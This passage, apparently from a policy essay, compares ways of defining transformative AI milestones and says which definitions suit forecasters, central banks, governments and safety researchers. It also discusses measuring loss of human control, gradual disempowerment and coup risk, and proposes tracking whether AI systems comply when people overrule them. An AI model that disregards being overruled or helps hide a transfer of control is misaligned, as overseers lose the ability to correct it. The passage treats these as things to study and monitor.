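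These measures come closest to measuring a shift of control, but people can delegate a decision without losing control of it. An autopilot flies an airliner for most of a journey, but the airline still decides where it goes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same distinction, noting that people routinely delegate while keeping the ability to change the goals and rules. It would therefore help to record how often people overrule AI systems, and whether the systems then comply. A company whose managers approve every AI recommendation within seconds has delegated more than its permission lists show. People planning a coup would also not report which decisions they had given to AI.

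Consumer spending's share of GDP is one rough indicator of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues note that it is about 70% in the United States. It would fall if an economy grew quickly mainly to serve AI operations, but it would also fall during an ordinary investment boom, and in China it has been around 40% for years.

### Who needs which definition

Cotra now argues that people should forecast different milestones for different purposes, and the definitions above do suit different people:

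- **Growth of 30%** suits forecasting competitions, and finance ministries that need to know how much tax they will collect.
- **Growth if people used AI wherever profitable** suits researchers who want to forecast the technology without also predicting regulation and adoption. They should state which growth model they are using.
- **TFP growth of three to five times the average** suits central banks and economists, who need to distinguish lasting gains in productivity from a construction boom.
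- **Abilities** suit governments designing taxes, benefits and safety rules, because developers can test for many abilities before they release a model.
- **Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels** suit defence and education ministries, which may face irreversible changes in their own areas long before the whole economy is different.
- **The point of no return** suits safety researchers and the people who fund them, who have to decide how soon their work must be finished to be of any use.

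If a law takes effect at a threshold, a court must be able to verify that the threshold has been reached, which rules out defining it as the point of no return. The law must also take effect early enough to make a difference, which could rule out a threshold based on economic growth. Tests of what models can do, combined with confidential reports on how much AI research is automated, would meet both requirements better than either definition.
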